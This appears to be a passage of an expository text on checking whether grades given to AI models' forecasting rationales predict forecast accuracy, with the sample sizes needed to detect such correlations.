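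The planner can find out whether the screen works for machines by grading rationales on several hundred open questions and waiting a few months for the outcomes. She would calculate the correlation between grade and accuracy separately for each model, so that differences in general capability between models can't produce it. Detecting a correlation of 0.19 with 80% power takes about 215 independent forecasts from one model, and detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780. If low grades don't predict poor forecasts on those questions, she has no reason to screen the 2045 answers by grade, though she can still correct any factual errors in them.
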